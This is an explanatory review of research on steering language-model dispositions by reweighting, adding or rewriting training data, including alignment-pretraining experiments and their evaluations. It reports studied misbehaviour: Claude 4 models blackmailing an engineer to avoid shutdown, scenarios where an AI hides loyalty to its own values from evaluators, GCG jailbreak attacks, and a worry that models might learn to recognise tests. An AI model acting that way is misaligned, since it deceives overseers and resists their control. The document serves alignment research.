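# Steering a Language Model's Behaviour by Reweighting a Small Part of Its Training Data

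## What reweighting training data means and how its effect is measured

Reweighting training data means changing how much individual examples count when a developer trains a machine learning model, without changing the text of the examples. An example can count twice, ten times, or not at all. Developers of large language models routinely reweight data to raise general quality, for instance by repeating good web pages and discarding poor ones. More recently, researchers have studied whether reweighting can also steer a model's dispositions, such as how readily it refuses dangerous requests, whether it admits ignorance, and whether it flatters the user.

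The idea is attractive because the data relevant to such habits is often a small part of the whole. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, learned to act as an assistant from 2,268,468 examples. Of these, 89,642, or just under 4 percent, come from safety datasets. If giving that 4 percent more or less weight changed the model's behaviour predictably, developers would have an easy way to adjust it.

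(The numbers inside a neural network also go by the name of weights. Data weights are a separate thing: they belong to the training examples, and the developer sets them.)

### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training runs in small batches, and after each batch an optimiser shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

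Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens of general text. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of fixed length, so one training item may hold a fragment of a long paper or several short pages. Midtraining works the same way on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran this stage for OLMo 2 1B, a smaller predecessor of Olmo 3. The stage contains about 12.2 million chunks of 4,096 tokens each.

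After pretraining, the model can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each item is a prompt with a response, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. In the usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Many recipes finish with reinforcement learning, where the model generates the responses itself and the developer supplies only prompts and a way of scoring the responses.

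For Olmo 3 Think 7B, Ettinger and colleagues report these amounts, leaving aside a stage of 50 billion tokens that teaches the model to handle long documents:

| Stage | One training item | What the loss or reward covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A chunk of text | Every token | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | A chunk of text | Every token | 100 billion tokens |
| SFT | A prompt and a response | The response | 2,268,468 examples |
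| DPO | A prompt and two responses | The gap between the responses | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt | Responses that the model generates | 104,869 prompts |

The same percentage therefore covers very different amounts of data at different stages. One percent of the pretraining text is 59 billion tokens, while one percent of the SFT data is about 22,700 conversations, few enough for a small team to inspect.

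### The weighted loss

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i when the model has parameters θ. Training with data weights minimises the sum

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ),

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use the simplest departure from this: they pick a set of examples, give all of them a common weight, and leave the rest at 1. A weight of 2 is their standard form of upweighting, and a weight of 0 is deletion.

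Selecting data fits the same formula, with a weight of 0 for each unselected example. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of the field, calls selection a "hard version" of reweighting. The survey also separates weights on single examples from weights on whole domains, such as all computer code or all encyclopedia text, where every document in the domain has the same weight.

Repeating a document in the training data gives it a whole-number weight. For web text, Ettinger and colleagues sort documents by quality and use a curve to set how often each quality level appears. In their illustration, the bottom 40 percent gets weight 0 and the top 5 percent appears seven times, the maximum they allow. They fit a separate curve for each of 24 topics, and the area under each curve is the average weight in that topic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same framework with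 twenty quality tiers.

There is some experimental support for treating each copy of a document as one unit of weight. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into midtraining up to 32 times and found that the gain in the model's log-likelihood for a paper grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. That result is about how well the model predicts the paper itself, which is much narrower than a disposition. Adding a copy is also not exactly the same in principle as adding a unit of weight, because the first copy has already changed the model by the time it trains on the second.

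Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the minimum of the sum where it was. What counts is the share of the total weight that a group of examples holds. Suppose a fraction p of N examples receives weight a and the others keep weight 1. The group's weight is apN, the others' is (1 − p)N, and the effective share of the group is

ap / (1 − p + ap).

Luo and colleagues reweight 1,600 of 64,000 SFT examples, or 2.5 percent. If the other examples have a weight of 1, a weight of 2 raises these examples' share of the total training weight to about 4.9 percent (0.05/1.025), and a weight of 10 raises it to about 20 percent (0.25/1.225). A developer would need a weight of 39 to raise it to half.

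| Fraction of the data | Share at weight 2 | Share at weight 7 | Share at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| 2.5% | 4.9% | 15.2% | 20.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 34.5% |

Upweighting some examples reduces every other example's share of the total training weight. When 2.5 percent of the examples have weight 2, each ordinary example loses about 2 percent of its former share, which is negligible. At weight 10 it loses about 18 percent, and a change in behaviour might then result as much from the reduced influence of the ordinary examples as from the upweighted ones.

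The share of the training data that a set of documents makes up also depends on the unit of counting. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted took up 0.197 percent of the chunks but only 0.135 percent of the tokens, because many did not fill their chunk. In SFT, if the loss is summed over tokens, a long response counts for more than a short one even when both have weight 1. Weight alone also doesn't determine how much the model learns from an example. An example's contribution to a parameter update is its weight times the gradient of its loss, which sets the direction and size of the change. If the model already predicts a response almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero, so doubling the example's weight has little effect.

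### Adding documents and rewriting responses

Research papers often use "data intervention" for operations that no choice of weights can reproduce, such as adding new documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, two of which received extra text about AI systems that other language models had written for the purpose. This text added 5 billion tokens to the 500 billion in pretraining and 500 million to the 50 billion in midtraining, about 1 percent each time. Tice and colleagues call this upsampling, but Ettinger and colleagues use that word for repeating documents already in the collection. In the formula, repeating a document raises its existing wᵢ, whereas adding a new one adds a term to the sum.

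The same experiment also includes a true case of reweighting. For one model, Tice and colleagues removed the documents flagged by a blocklist of AI-related terms, which made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and replaced them by resampling the remaining data. This gave the flagged documents a weight of 0 and the others an average weight of about 1.1.

Rewriting keeps a prompt and replaces the response. In one SFT example from the study by Luo and colleagues, a user asks whether two musical works are similar, or whether the model does not know them. The original response confidently compares them. Upweighting this example trains the model more strongly to give confident comparisons, and deleting it removes that training signal. Rewriting the response so that it declines to answer trains the model to decline instead. The number of examples and their weights stay the same, but the example's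 gradient points in a different direction, whereas reweighting can only change the gradient's length.

Wu's survey classifies these operations by how they relate to existing data. New versions of existing examples count as augmentation, while text created from scratch falls outside "data optimization". This distinction matters because a large effect from new documents or responses is weak evidence about the effect of doubling the weight of existing ones.

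### Scoring a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency of a model across many prompts, so a single answer cannot establish one. Researchers measure it as a rate or an average over a fixed set of prompts, and the size of the set limits how small a difference they can detect. For example, a rate near one half on 100 prompts has a standard error of five percentage points.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A second model usually judges the responses; Luo and colleagues use WildGuard, a classifier trained for that job, for most of their safety tests. A model that declined everything would score perfectly, so the refusal rate should be reported with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill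 a process on a computer. Neither rate measures whether the model's answers were useful or whether it would still have refused if the user had tried again.

Abstention means declining a question that nobody can reliably answer, for example because it rests on a false premise. Luo and colleagues score it separately from refusal, since uncertainty and policy are different reasons for declining. Their main measure is abstention recall:

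recall = (unanswerable questions on which the model abstains) / (all unanswerable questions).

A model that always abstains would also get perfect recall, so the evaluation measures precision too, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B had a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.77. It answered more than half of the unanswerable questions, and nearly a quarter of its abstentions were on answerable ones. The judge checks only whether a response abstains, so a stock phrase scores the same as a correct explanation of why the question has no answer.

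Character traits such as generosity or flattery often can't be measured by counting correct answers. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to rate how strongly each response expresses a trait, from 0 to 100. It separately records the tested model's decisions, such as how many dollars it shares with another player. Recording decisions separately is useful because the judge's rating may reflect warm wording more than conduct. The ratings could also change with a different judge or a different definition of the trait.

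Tice and colleagues measure misalignment without a judge by giving a model 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned course of action, and counting how often it picks the misaligned one. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent. They average over eight prompt formats, made up of four phrasings with the answers in both orders, to keep wording and position from driving the result. They acknowledge that each scenario is a single turn with only two options, and that the score captures a propensity without testing whether the model would carry out the act. A model that reliably recognises the aligned option in a list might still behave differently in a long task where no options are listed.

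### Retraining and the random control

Measuring the effect of a change in data weights requires training at least two models from the same starting point, one with the change and one without. Training a finished model further would mix the effect of the new weights with the effect of extra training. Luo and colleagues retrain from the same base model for every intervention and keep the order of the data fixed. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt the exact data order of an official OLMo 2 run, swapped in their own documents at chosen positions, and used the official model as the control. Because each document replaced existing text, both models trained on the same number of tokens. Deleting examples without replacing them also shortens the run. At the batch size of 128 that Luo and colleagues use, removing 1,600 examples out of 64,000 cuts about a dozen updates.

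Comparing the result with an untouched baseline cannot show that the choice of examples mattered, because any change to 2.5 percent of the data will move some scores. A random control therefore applies the same operation, with the same weight, to the same number of randomly chosen examples. When Luo and colleagues deleted random examples from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 7B, its score on XSTest rose from 0.516 to 0.600, where higher means fewer needless refusals. Deleting examples selected for their estimated effect on refusal changed the score less, lowering it to 0.472 for one set and leaving it unchanged for the other. Without the random run, an eight-point shift after a targeted deletion would have seemed to show that the selection worked.

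Comparison with a random control can also show that the selection of examples caused only part of a real gain. Luo and colleagues ranked examples by influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would affect the model, and rewrote the responses at the bottom of the ranking as abstentions. Abstention recall in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, rose from 0.420 to 0.493. Rewriting random examples in the same way raised it to 0.475, so less than 2 of the 7 percentage points gained were due to the selection. Using examples from the top of the ranking raised recall to 0.628, and most of that gain was due to the selection. Results can vary from one random set to another, so it is better to use several.

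How closely the control resembles the treated examples matters too. Banaei and colleagues paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose which of each pair to insert. Scientific papers that appeared in neither run still gained 0.042 nats per token in log-likelihood (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm) because the treated model had trained on other scientific papers. Training on a particular paper raised its log-likelihood by only a further 0.023. Similarly, in work on dispositions, any batch of safety conversations might have worked as well as the ones chosen, and a control made of random examples from the whole dataset would not reveal this.

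Training itself also involves chance. A random seed sets the order of the data and, in training from scratch, the initial parameters. Using the same seed for both models makes a comparison cleaner, but only repeating the training with other seeds can show that the effect does not depend on one particular order. Repeating the evaluation of a finished model is no substitute, because it measures only the noise in testing. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated each of 14 models three times and found typical standard deviations from about 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 1.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

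A fine-tuning run on 64,000 examples takes little enough computing that researchers can repeat it for many selections and random sets. But each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and they could not afford to repeat the training with other seeds. Their error bars therefore show variation across the eight prompt formats, and it is unknown how much the results would change in a second pretraining run.

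## Adding about one percent of documents to pretraining

Much of what people write about artificial intelligence describes machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. A language model trains on this text and is later told to act as an AI assistant. If it has learned from the text that AI systems usually behave badly, it may behave badly in that role. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

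Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training models from scratch on collections of text that differed in what they contained about AI systems. Others had already tried to shape a model's values during pretraining. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues incorporated human preferences by adding control sequences, which mark passages as desirable or undesirable so that a model can learn from bad text without treating it as an example to follow. In 2025 Maini and colleagues paraphrased harmful material to put it in context, as part of their work on "safety pretraining".

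### How the questions and documents were made

Tice and colleagues first built the test by giving Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, writings on AI risk and asking it to invent scenarios with two possible actions. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 were based on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the other 1,503 on ten chapters of an AI safety textbook. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it adopt the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The researchers told Claude to write misaligned options that would look useful to the AI and not cartoonishly evil.

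The researchers checked the answer key by putting the questions to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A few labels are still debatable. In one question, the model has been told to keep its instructions confidential, and a user asks whether hidden instructions are influencing it. The answer key labels keeping them confidential as misaligned.

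For each question drawn from the articles, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction or film summaries. The models were told to explain why the AI chose one action and rejected the other, without copying the options word for word. The full set contained 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, or roughly two million tokens of aligned text per question. No documents were written for the textbook questions, so researchers could use those questions to test whether any effect extended beyond the scenarios in the training text.

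### Results before fine-tuning

The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the misaligned option in tests by Tice and colleagues. "Matched" questions have corresponding documents, and "held-out" questions come from the textbook. The last two columns show the models after SFT and DPO, given an opening instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Matched, before | Held-out, before | Matched, after | Held-out, after |
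|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
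| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Before fine-tuning, aligned documents spread throughout training cut the misaligned rate from 45 to 9 percent on matched questions and from 40 to 6 percent on held-out ones. Filtering out discussion of AI helped much less, lowering the matched rate to 31 percent. The aligned and misaligned documents cover the same scenarios in the same forms and similar amounts, and differ mainly in what the AI does. The gap of more than 40 points between the models trained on them is therefore hard to attribute to extra text about AI in general.

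The evidence that misaligned documents do harm is weaker when they are spread throughout training. They raised the matched rate by only 6 points, to 51 percent, about what random choice would give, and left the held-out rate at 40 percent. With one training run per version, a 6-point difference could be due to chance.

Documents added late had a much larger effect. Tice and colleagues added them only during midtraining for one pair of models. Another pair finished ordinary midtraining and then trained on a further billion tokens, half from the new documents and half repeated from midtraining. Each model trained on about 500 million tokens of new documents, which was roughly 0.1 percent of all its training text and about a tenth of what the full-run models received. Misaligned documents raised the held-out rate to 60 and 68 percent in the two pairs, and aligned documents lowered it to 4 and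 below 1 percent.

Recency may be part of the explanation, since little other text followed the documents. But it doesn't explain why the model that saw misaligned documents throughout became markedly less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the share of such documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. They also found that rates usually settled early in midtraining, so even fewer documents might have been enough.

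### Results after fine-tuning

All the models were then fine-tuned on the same 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had trained on aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Without that instruction, the rates were 13 and 35 percent.

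The model trained on misaligned documents throughout also ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21 percent. That was an improvement of about 13 points, just over half the 24-point improvement from aligned documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. But the models given misaligned documents late remained worse than the unfiltered model, at 42 and 43 percent. Aligned documents, by contrast, lowered the final rate at every insertion point.

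Adding aligned documents after midtraining worked as well as spreading them through the whole run when the instruction was present (both about 9 percent), and nearly as well without it (15 against 13 percent). This is convenient for developers, who could add such documents to an existing base model and try several versions. Generating a billion tokens of documents cost about $500, while training one of these models from scratch cost about $35,000.

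Fine-tuning also undid some of the benefit. The model that received aligned documents last went from 1 to 15 percent without the instruction. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety conversations in fine-tuning, which mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests from users, and the documents, which concern deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

The documents helped a weak model a great deal, but far more capable open models reached similar scores by other means. OLMo 2 7B, which never trained on these documents, scored 7.7 percent on the matched questions with the same instruction, slightly better than the best unfiltered model with aligned documents. Olmo 3 7B scored 13.3 percent. The two models averaged 64 and 66 percent on seven capability tests, compared with 49 percent for the unfiltered model.

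How long the effect lasts depends on later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on a further 729 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and their rates of misalignment barely changed. A December 2025 draft had reported that 120 million tokens of such data returned the unfiltered and misaligned models to their earlier rates, while the aligned model stayed aligned, but Tice and colleagues withdrew that claim after repeating the test with far more data. Aligned documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training data causes broad bad behaviour. All four main versions gave broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice.

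Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the average over the seven capability tests from 49 to 45 percent, and adding them late lowered it to 47 percent. The model that got them throughout lost most on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions (from 85 to 74 percent), and PIQA, a test of physical common sense (from 66 to 55). The two models given documents late each lost 6 points on MMLU. Adding misaligned documents throughout training also lowered the average, to 46 percent, so the loss probably has little to do with good behaviour itself. The base collection had been tuned to do well on several of these tests, so any addition might lower the scores.

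### New text and closely related questions

The filtered version is the most relevant to a developer who wants to steer a model by reweighting. It beat the unfiltered model by 14 points on matched questions before fine-tuning and by 6 points afterwards. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stories about dangerous AI, because the blocklist also included technical terms such as "neural networks" and the names of AI companies, and the most common triggers were technical.

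The experiment did not test upweighting existing accounts of well-behaved AI, which may be impractical because such text seems to be rare. Tice and colleagues found only rare examples while labelling 529 documents to check their filter. If such accounts made up 0.01 percent of a collection, they would need a weight of about 100 to reach 1 percent, and the model would train on the same few documents a hundred times. The synthetic documents, by contrast, included thousands of different treatments of each scenario.

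The scenario documents also closely resembled the test questions. Results on the textbook questions rule out the possibility that the models had only memorised answers to particular scenarios, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same themes. A side experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that this similarity matters. They tried two collections of fiction with admirable AI characters, one of 346 million tokens and one of 881 million. Models trained on either collection did far worse on the questions than models trained on the scenario documents. The researchers say similarity to the evaluation may be the main reason, though they also note that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery.

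On personality questionnaires, models pretrained with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly differed on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and openness. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences.

Tice and colleagues say they used multiple-choice questions because models of 6.9 billion parameters cannot carry out long tasks with tools, and because they preferred to train several small models rather than one large one. They also offer some evidence that scores on the questions are related to real misbehaviour, since models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice scored much worse. This supports using the test to detect gross misalignment, but not to predict behaviour in long tasks.

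### A test with reasoning, chat and agents

A larger model could be tested in more realistic settings, where the results were much less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, used the documents from Tice and colleagues to train a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. Another trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this step. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

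On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with the copy trained on aligned documents doing best and the one trained on misaligned documents doing worst. All three scored much higher than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller.

The order did not hold in OpenAI's seven chat evaluations, which included one for deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT traffic and one for compliance with the company's published rules for model behaviour. The aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned copy did better in a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy with no added documents on every chat evaluation. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly in agentic tests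 for covert rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks.

OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, whatever the AI in them did. That would fit the odd result in the smaller models, where misaligned documents throughout training also led to a better score after fine-tuning. The researchers also raise the concern that documents full of AI safety tests might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested.

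The replication was inexact because it used a larger model, documents with no other text mixed in, and a different kind of later training. The researchers also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that gains on the multiple-choice questions do not always carry over to conversations or agentic work.

### Documents about a developer's intended values

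Anthropic has had more success with a different kind of document. The company publishes a constitution, which describes the values and character it intends its Claude models to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in agentic tasks the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

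To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues continued training base models on documents written by language models. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who follow it. They then briefly fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats. Training on a large collection of both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not written about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has applied techniques from this work to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

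The blackmail result is stronger evidence of generalisation than a multiple-choice score, because the documents resemble the test much less and the model has to decide what to do in an unfolding situation. However, the baseline model in the stories-only experiment skipped the document stage, so the result does not show how an equal amount of unrelated text would have affected behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

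In another experiment, the researchers used conversations instead of documents, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This reduced misbehaviour in three test scenarios about as much as 85 million tokens of transcripts built to resemble the tests. Kutasov and colleagues believe that explaining the reasons for good behaviour teaches more than showing the behaviour alone. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) report in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* that chat fine-tuning also robustly instilled the intended traits in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which showed them even in situations unlike the training data.

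The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a sufficiently capable model will recognise the synthetic documents as fabrications, since nothing else in its training text refers to them, and may come to mistrust the people who made them. A reply to the essay proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. It cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked. The essay presents the mistrust as speculation, and the study was of current models, so neither settles what a more capable model would do.

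Another weakness, for which the evidence is firmer, is that a few later examples can override the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 percent.

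The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a chat-based evaluation would have missed the change. The 164 examples had two advantages over the documents, since they came last and showed the exact choice that the test measured. But developers fine-tune on millions of examples from many sources, and a few percent of those examples could easily conflict with the values in earlier documents.

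Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37 and 26 percent. The gains were smaller when the documents described those rules without worked examples. Most of these figures come from a single training run in one invented setting, but the study had an unrelated-text control, which Anthropic's experiment on stories lacked.

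## When the data appears in training and how often it is repeated

After deciding which data to emphasise, a developer must still choose when the model trains on it and how many times. The schedule can reverse the data's effect. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents made the fine-tuned model worse when they appeared late in training but improved it when they appeared throughout.

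### Starting safety data at different points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, and varied the point from which they mixed in safety data.

The safety data came from *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 study by Maini and colleagues. The study's full method cut the success rate of attacks on standard safety benchmarks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The data includes paraphrases that explain why harmful material is dangerous, and conversations, made from the worst web pages, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. It also includes harmful text with a warning tag scattered through it, so that the model learns to predict the tag when a passage turns harmful. A generation method called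 SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

The four schedules introduced this data at the start (0 percent), after 120 billion tokens (20 percent), after 360 billion (60 percent), or never (100 percent). Before a model received this data, it trained only on text rated as safe, so the last schedule amounts to filtering out harmful text for the whole run.

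Sam and colleagues tested each model right after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after one further training pass over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. To measure over-refusal, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the models' responses to harmless requests. The table shows which starting points did best.

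| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful completions before instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Over-refusal | 0% or 20%, slightly | Later starts, slightly |

Sam and colleagues conclude that adding the safety data earlier is generally better, which fits the SafeBeam results more closely than the others. With ordinary sampling, it usually helped to train on safe text for a while before adding the safety data. The model that never received the safety data was the least safe straight after pretraining, so filtering alone was a poor substitute.

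The schedules differed most clearly after the mathematics training. Instruction tuning had lowered the attack success rate to a few percent under every schedule, but a single pass over harmless problems reversed much of that reduction. Sam and colleagues plot the resulting rates on a scale that reaches 60 percent. The choice of schedule therefore matters most to a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model.

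Starting early also made it slightly easier to separate safe from unsafe text with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In the final layer, probe scores for all schedules were between about 0.78 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results concern a disposition, but they have several limits. Starting later shortens the stretch of training that contains safety data from 600 billion tokens to 480 or 240 billion, so the schedules differ in the amount of safety data as well as its timing. All three schedules with safety data continued it to the end, so no model received it only early in training. The error bars reflect repeated sampling from finished models, not repeated pretraining. Much of the safety data was newly written, so the study is better evidence about when to intervene than about how to weight existing documents.

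*Beyond Safe Data* further supports spreading safety material throughout pretraining. It inserts short reflections on the safety of the preceding text at regular intervals in the data. In models of the same size, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including fine-tuning attacks.

### Influence that peaks, fades or changes sign

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect timing to matter. Influence functions and other methods of attributing a behaviour to particular training examples usually give each example a single score based on the finished model. Lee and colleagues argue that a single score can be misleading, because neural networks learn in stages and an example that helps in one stage may do harm in the next.

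The toy model is a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. During the first stage, training on the dog also lowers the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog raises the sparrow's loss. Giving the dog extra weight would therefore lower the sparrow's loss early in training and raise it later.

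To confirm that timing was the cause, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data. Learning about the cat suffered most when they removed the dog around pass 3,000 and improved most when they removed it around pass 6,000.

The theory describes a transition between stages as a shift between two groups of solutions. Suppose that models sampled near the current one belong to the old group with probability π and to the new group with probability 1 − π. Lee and colleagues measure influence by how the losses on two examples, i and j, vary together across the sampled models. This covariance is the average covariance within the groups plus

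π(1 − π) Δᵢ Δⱼ,

where Δᵢ is the difference between the groups in the average loss on example i. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the transition but only about 0.05 when π is 0.95, so influence can peak during a transition and then fade. If the new solutions lower the loss on both examples, this term makes them help each other. If the new solutions lower one loss and raise the other, it makes them interfere, and the total can change sign.

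Similar patterns appear in Pythia-14M, a small language model. Very early in training, training on opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere with each other. Tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the same text influenced each other increasingly for about 30,000 steps, after which the influence declined.

Lee and colleagues also ran a true reweighting experiment. They trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on pattern-completing tokens by 4 during a single 500-step window. They tracked the formation of induction heads, components that continue a pattern by copying from earlier text. Without extra weight, these heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or kept stable ones from forming. It made little difference in the window that began at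 step 2,000, but in the windows that began at steps 4,000 and 5,000 it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Every run used the same initial parameters and data order, so the timing of the extra weight accounts for the differences.

An example's score from a finished model estimates the effect of a small change at that point in training. A developer who uses the score to set weights from the first step of a new run assumes that the example had the same kind of effect throughout. That assumption is probably safer for a short fine-tuning stage than for a whole pretraining run. Adding up scores from many checkpoints takes the path of training into account, but opposite effects can cancel, as Lee and colleagues point out. An example that helps early and hurts late might score close to zero, although a developer could gain by giving it extra weight early and dropping it later.

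This evidence covers loss and a copying skill in very small models. It is still an open question whether habits such as refusal or flattery develop through similar stages.

### When copies and weights differ

Showing an example k times is the same as giving it weight k only if all the copies fall in one batch and the rest of the batch stays the same, so that the optimiser adds up k identical gradients. If the copies fall in different batches, the model changes between them.

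Repeating an example k times can have a different effect from giving it weight k in a single update. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its loss is ½hθ², with the minimum at zero, and the learning rate is η. One update at weight k multiplies θ by 1 − kηh, while k ordinary updates multiply it by (1 − ηh)ᵏ. The two results are nearly equal when kηh is small. With ηh = 0.1, ten ordinary updates reduce θ to 35 percent of its starting value, whereas one update at weight 10 reduces it to zero. Twenty ordinary updates reduce θ to 12 percent, but one update at weight 20 overshoots and leaves it as far from the minimum as it started. Each added repeat therefore changes θ less than the one before, while a large weight can make training unstable.

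Common optimisers such as Adam widen the gap between weighting an example and repeating it, since they divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A weight of k may therefore increase the effect of an example that dominates its batch by much less than a factor of k, while k copies in separate batches each get their own update. Copies also either displace other text or lengthen the run.

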